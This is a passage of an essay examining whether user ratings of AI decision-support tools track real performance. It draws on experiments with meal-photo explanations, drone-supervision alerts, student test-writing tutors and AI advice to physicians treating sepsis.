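| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| "I trust this AI" (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| "This AI helped me" (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 3.65 |
| Chose it as the more helpful | 68% | 32% |
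| Preferred it overall | 63% | 37% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients over the one that showed similar meals, but they caught its errors less often. The difference in average helpfulness ratings could have been chance, but when people had to choose the more helpful AI, a clear majority chose the one with the list. Weighting the last two rows by how often the AI was right gives an overall accuracy of about 73% with the list and 74% with the similar meals. People favored the list by similar margins on trust, preference and help, though it had not made them more accurate. When asked which AI helped more, they may have answered based on which one they liked more overall.

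That question was a single item, and none of the others came from Davis's scale, so the experiment does not show how people would have answered his six items. It does show that preferences depend on the task. Another 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation but had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and 62% preferred the similar meals. So did 8 of 11 people who made their own decisions while thinking aloud. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting and thinking aloud both forced people to work through explanations they could otherwise skip. Likewise, a doctor trying to understand at a demonstration how a tool reaches its recommendations may prefer a different design from the one she would prefer on a night shift.

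### Whether higher-rated tools help more

In some experiments, ratings and performance agree. The participants in *Must AI Spell It Out?* who marked alerts as helpful or unhelpful supervised four simulated delivery drones and had to click on any reading that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about some of the problems to come. One spoken assistant announced every problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. The other shortened or left out what the briefing had already covered, which left time to mention problems participants did not expect.

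The 58 people with the second assistant caught 85.8% of the critical problems, compared with 78.5% for the 56 people with the first, simpler assistant. The group with the second assistant also marked it as helpful in more scenes. The researchers never told participants how well they were doing, so people were not simply repeating their scores. The gap in ratings widened over the session because people with the simpler assistant gradually marked it as helpful less often.

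The participants had better evidence for their ratings than most users of decision-support tools have. When an alert directed someone to a reading she had not noticed, she knew what she would have missed without it. She rated the assistant after a scene lasting about 17 seconds, before she could forget. The simpler assistant never identified problems that arose late in a scene, so its users could also notice what it missed.

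The agreement is between the averages of two groups that both had an assistant, so it doesn't show that the individuals who thought most highly of their assistant caught the most problems. There is some evidence about individuals from Stall Catchers, where players who had improved with the AI rated it as more helpful than players who had got worse did.

Helpfulness ratings also matched accuracy in one of Buçinca and colleagues' comparisons. People who saw either kind of explanation rated the AI 3.78 for helpfulness and answered 74% of the questions correctly. People who saw the AI's recommendations without explanations rated it 3.26 and answered 68% correctly. In another comparison, however, people rated the ingredient list higher on the same item even though it had no advantage in accuracy.

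*Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that is harder to interpret. In it, 18 students had to write tests that would reveal faults in two short programs. Ten used a general AI assistant such as ChatGPT, which could write the tests for them. Eight used TestCompass, an AI tutor that pointed out what they had not yet tested but left the writing to them.

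| | General AI | TestCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Requirements tested, first program | 90.8% | 85.4% |
| Requirements tested, second program | 96.2% | 89.4% |
| Deliberate faults detected, first program | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| Deliberate faults detected, second program | 91.5% | 80.8% |

The difference in helpfulness ratings was statistically significant, while none of the performance differences in the table was. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest that perceived helpfulness may not fully reflect how effective a tool is. But the average in every row favours the tool that students rated higher, as do two further measures of how much of each program the tests exercised. With so few students, only a very large difference would have been significant.

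The averages may also exaggerate the general assistants' advantage, because a few weak results can pull down the average of eight people. On the first program, four of the eight TestCompass users tested every requirement, as did four of the ten who used general AI. The experiment is too small to show whether the tool that students rated higher also produced better tests.

### Physicians treating sepsis

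*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the case of the doctor and her antibiotic tool. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Physicians must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI found the 100 most similar patients in a database and favoured the treatment that was followed by the fewest deaths. Its recommendations were better overall than the decisions of the original physicians when both were judged on 6,928 past patients. They were less reliable in complex cases, which the researchers chose for the experiment because physicians most want support with them.

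The 228 critical care physicians in the analysis each chose treatments for four to six written cases, with 14 to 16 options per case. They decided one randomly chosen case without the AI's advice and saw the advice in one of three formats for the others. Beforehand, five experienced specialists had scored every option from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A decision counted as optimal if no other option for that patient had a higher score.

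| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but no format differed significantly from working without advice. The single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077 after adjustment for multiple comparisons), so it may have helped, but the experiment did not show that it did.

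At the end, the physicians rated their version of the AI on five scales adapted from TAM3, and the researchers added the ratings together. The totals did not differ significantly between formats (p = 0.275), and neither did any of the five scales, even though decisions were best with the single recommendation and worst with the options to avoid. A hospital choosing between the formats on these ratings would have had little reason to pick the one that led to better decisions.

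The experiment could have missed a modest preference for the better format, even though the difference in ratings was not significant. With about 76 physicians per format, the margin of error on the difference between two averages is roughly a third of a standard deviation. The test result implies that format accounted for only about 1% of the variation in ratings among these physicians. Sivaraman and colleagues also did not report whether physicians who gave higher ratings made better decisions.

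The physicians had little basis for comparison. Each saw only one format and did not know that others existed, and nobody told them which treatments the specialists had scored highest. They had made one decision without the AI, but on a different patient. The drone supervisors, by contrast, could see a missed reading as soon as the assistant mentioned it.

Physicians may also have found it hard to notice how the advice helped. The single recommendation was often poor, but in those cases physicians tended to choose a treatment close to it on the grid of options, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the vasopressors. These neighbouring treatments were optimal far more often than those further away. The researchers think that disagreeing with a recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient. A physician who remembers only rejecting the AI's plan could easily conclude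 that the plan had contributed nothing.

Physicians' written comments distinguished the formats better than their ratings did. Of those who saw options to avoid, 23 said they would rather hear what to do than what not to do. Five in that group complained of extra burden, compared with three who saw options to consider and none who saw a single recommendation. Seven of the twelve who said the AI had helped them reconsider their plan had seen the single recommendation. These numbers are small, and 70 of the 228 physicians wrote nothing. Eight physicians who saw the single recommendation, the better format, also said that it went against usual practice. Still, the comments suggest that physicians noticed differences that their combined ratings did not show.

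The cases were written descriptions, and the typical physician finished the study in 18 minutes. Most of the physicians worked at academic hospitals and had agreed to take part in research on AI. The result may not hold for simpler cases, in which the AI's advice was better, or for a tool that physicians have used for months.

### Better at what

A person can judge a tool's effect correctly even when it is not the effect that matters for their job. After each scene, the people supervising drones marked which readings they thought had been critical, and the two groups were about equally accurate. The better assistant helped people act in time but did not leave them with a better picture of what had happened. That may be enough for someone who only has to react, but not for a supervisor who has to brief the next shift, and her employer would not learn of the problem from her helpfulness ratings.

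The obvious measure of performance for the students who wrote software tests was the quality of the tests, but their teachers would also care whether they had learned to write tests themselves. On the first program, TestCompass users spent 73% of their time working on tests, compared with 32% for users of general AI. On the second, the shares were 59% and 23%. Fang and colleagues did not test what students had learned, and students in both groups rated their own knowledge the same before and after. But three of the ten users of general AI rated it as very helpful and gave it only 1 or 2 out of 5 when asked whether they would recommend it to future students. They may have thought it helped with the exercise but wasn't good for students.

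In the experiment with photographs of meals, the better explanation depends on how much the AI's errors matter. The list of ingredients raised accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right, a difference that could be chance, and lowered it by 15 when the AI was wrong. If these figures hold, the two explanations lead to equally many correct answers when

3p = 15(1 − p)

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right. The solution is p = 0.83. With an AI that is right more often than that, the people who chose the ingredient list as more helpful would be correct about average accuracy. A hospital might still prefer the other explanation if the AI's rare mistakes are the ones that kill patients.

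Researchers can also disagree about the outcome. In the sepsis experiment, the specialists' scores are a substitute for the outcome that matters, which is whether the patient survives. The specialists' individual scores differed by more than three points for 28 of the 88 treatments, so they had to agree on those scores by discussion. In *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions*, expert judges standing in for senior managers struggled to recognise which decisions were objectively better.

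When a physician's opinion of a tool conflicts with a panel's scores, the physician may still be right. But the sepsis specialists scored the treatments without seeing the AI's advice, so they could not favour one format over another. Their scores are therefore more trustworthy for comparing the formats than for judging whether a particular physician was right.

Respondents to Davis's scale decide for themselves what counts as performance. If a doctor rates the antibiotic tool highly because it saves her an hour a day, her rating is evidence of a real benefit, but not of the better decisions the hospital wanted.

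### Why researchers still ask

The most practical argument for ratings is their low cost. The sepsis experiment cost about $125,000. METR paid its developers about $74,000 ($150 an hour for roughly 490 hours) and then labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand. A hospital can add six questions to a staff survey for almost nothing and repeat them every few months. For many decisions, such as how to manage a patient with several illnesses, the hospital may also have no agreed measure of decision quality to use instead.

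Ratings also cover things that performance measures miss. Researchers testing the drone assistants worried that shorter alerts would make the task more tiring, because people had to work out which drone an alert referred to. They could check this only by asking people, and found no sign of greater mental demand or frustration. If two tools lead to equally good prescriptions but one leaves doctors exhausted, a hospital has good reason to prefer the other.

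The third argument, which Davis began with, is that a tool nobody uses brings no benefit. The managers' tool in the marketing experiments improved decisions, but people who cannot see an improvement may go back to their spreadsheets. A hospital can treat a low rating as a warning that its doctors are about to stop using a tool, even if they are wrong about it.

These are good reasons to collect ratings, but none of them supports using a rating to measure whether a tool improves decisions. Ratings can be an easy way to learn how a tool affects workload, but that doesn't show whether decisions are better. If doctors overrate a tool and use it heavily, a high rating may even make the harm harder to find, because the hospital will see no reason to look for it.

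Researchers can give people better information for judging a tool's usefulness. *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions* recommends telling users the likely results of different options so that they can see what the system adds. If a hospital recorded doctors' first choices, it could show each doctor how hers compared with her final prescriptions and the laboratory results before she next rated the tool. The hospital could assess the tool from the same evidence, so it would not need her rating.
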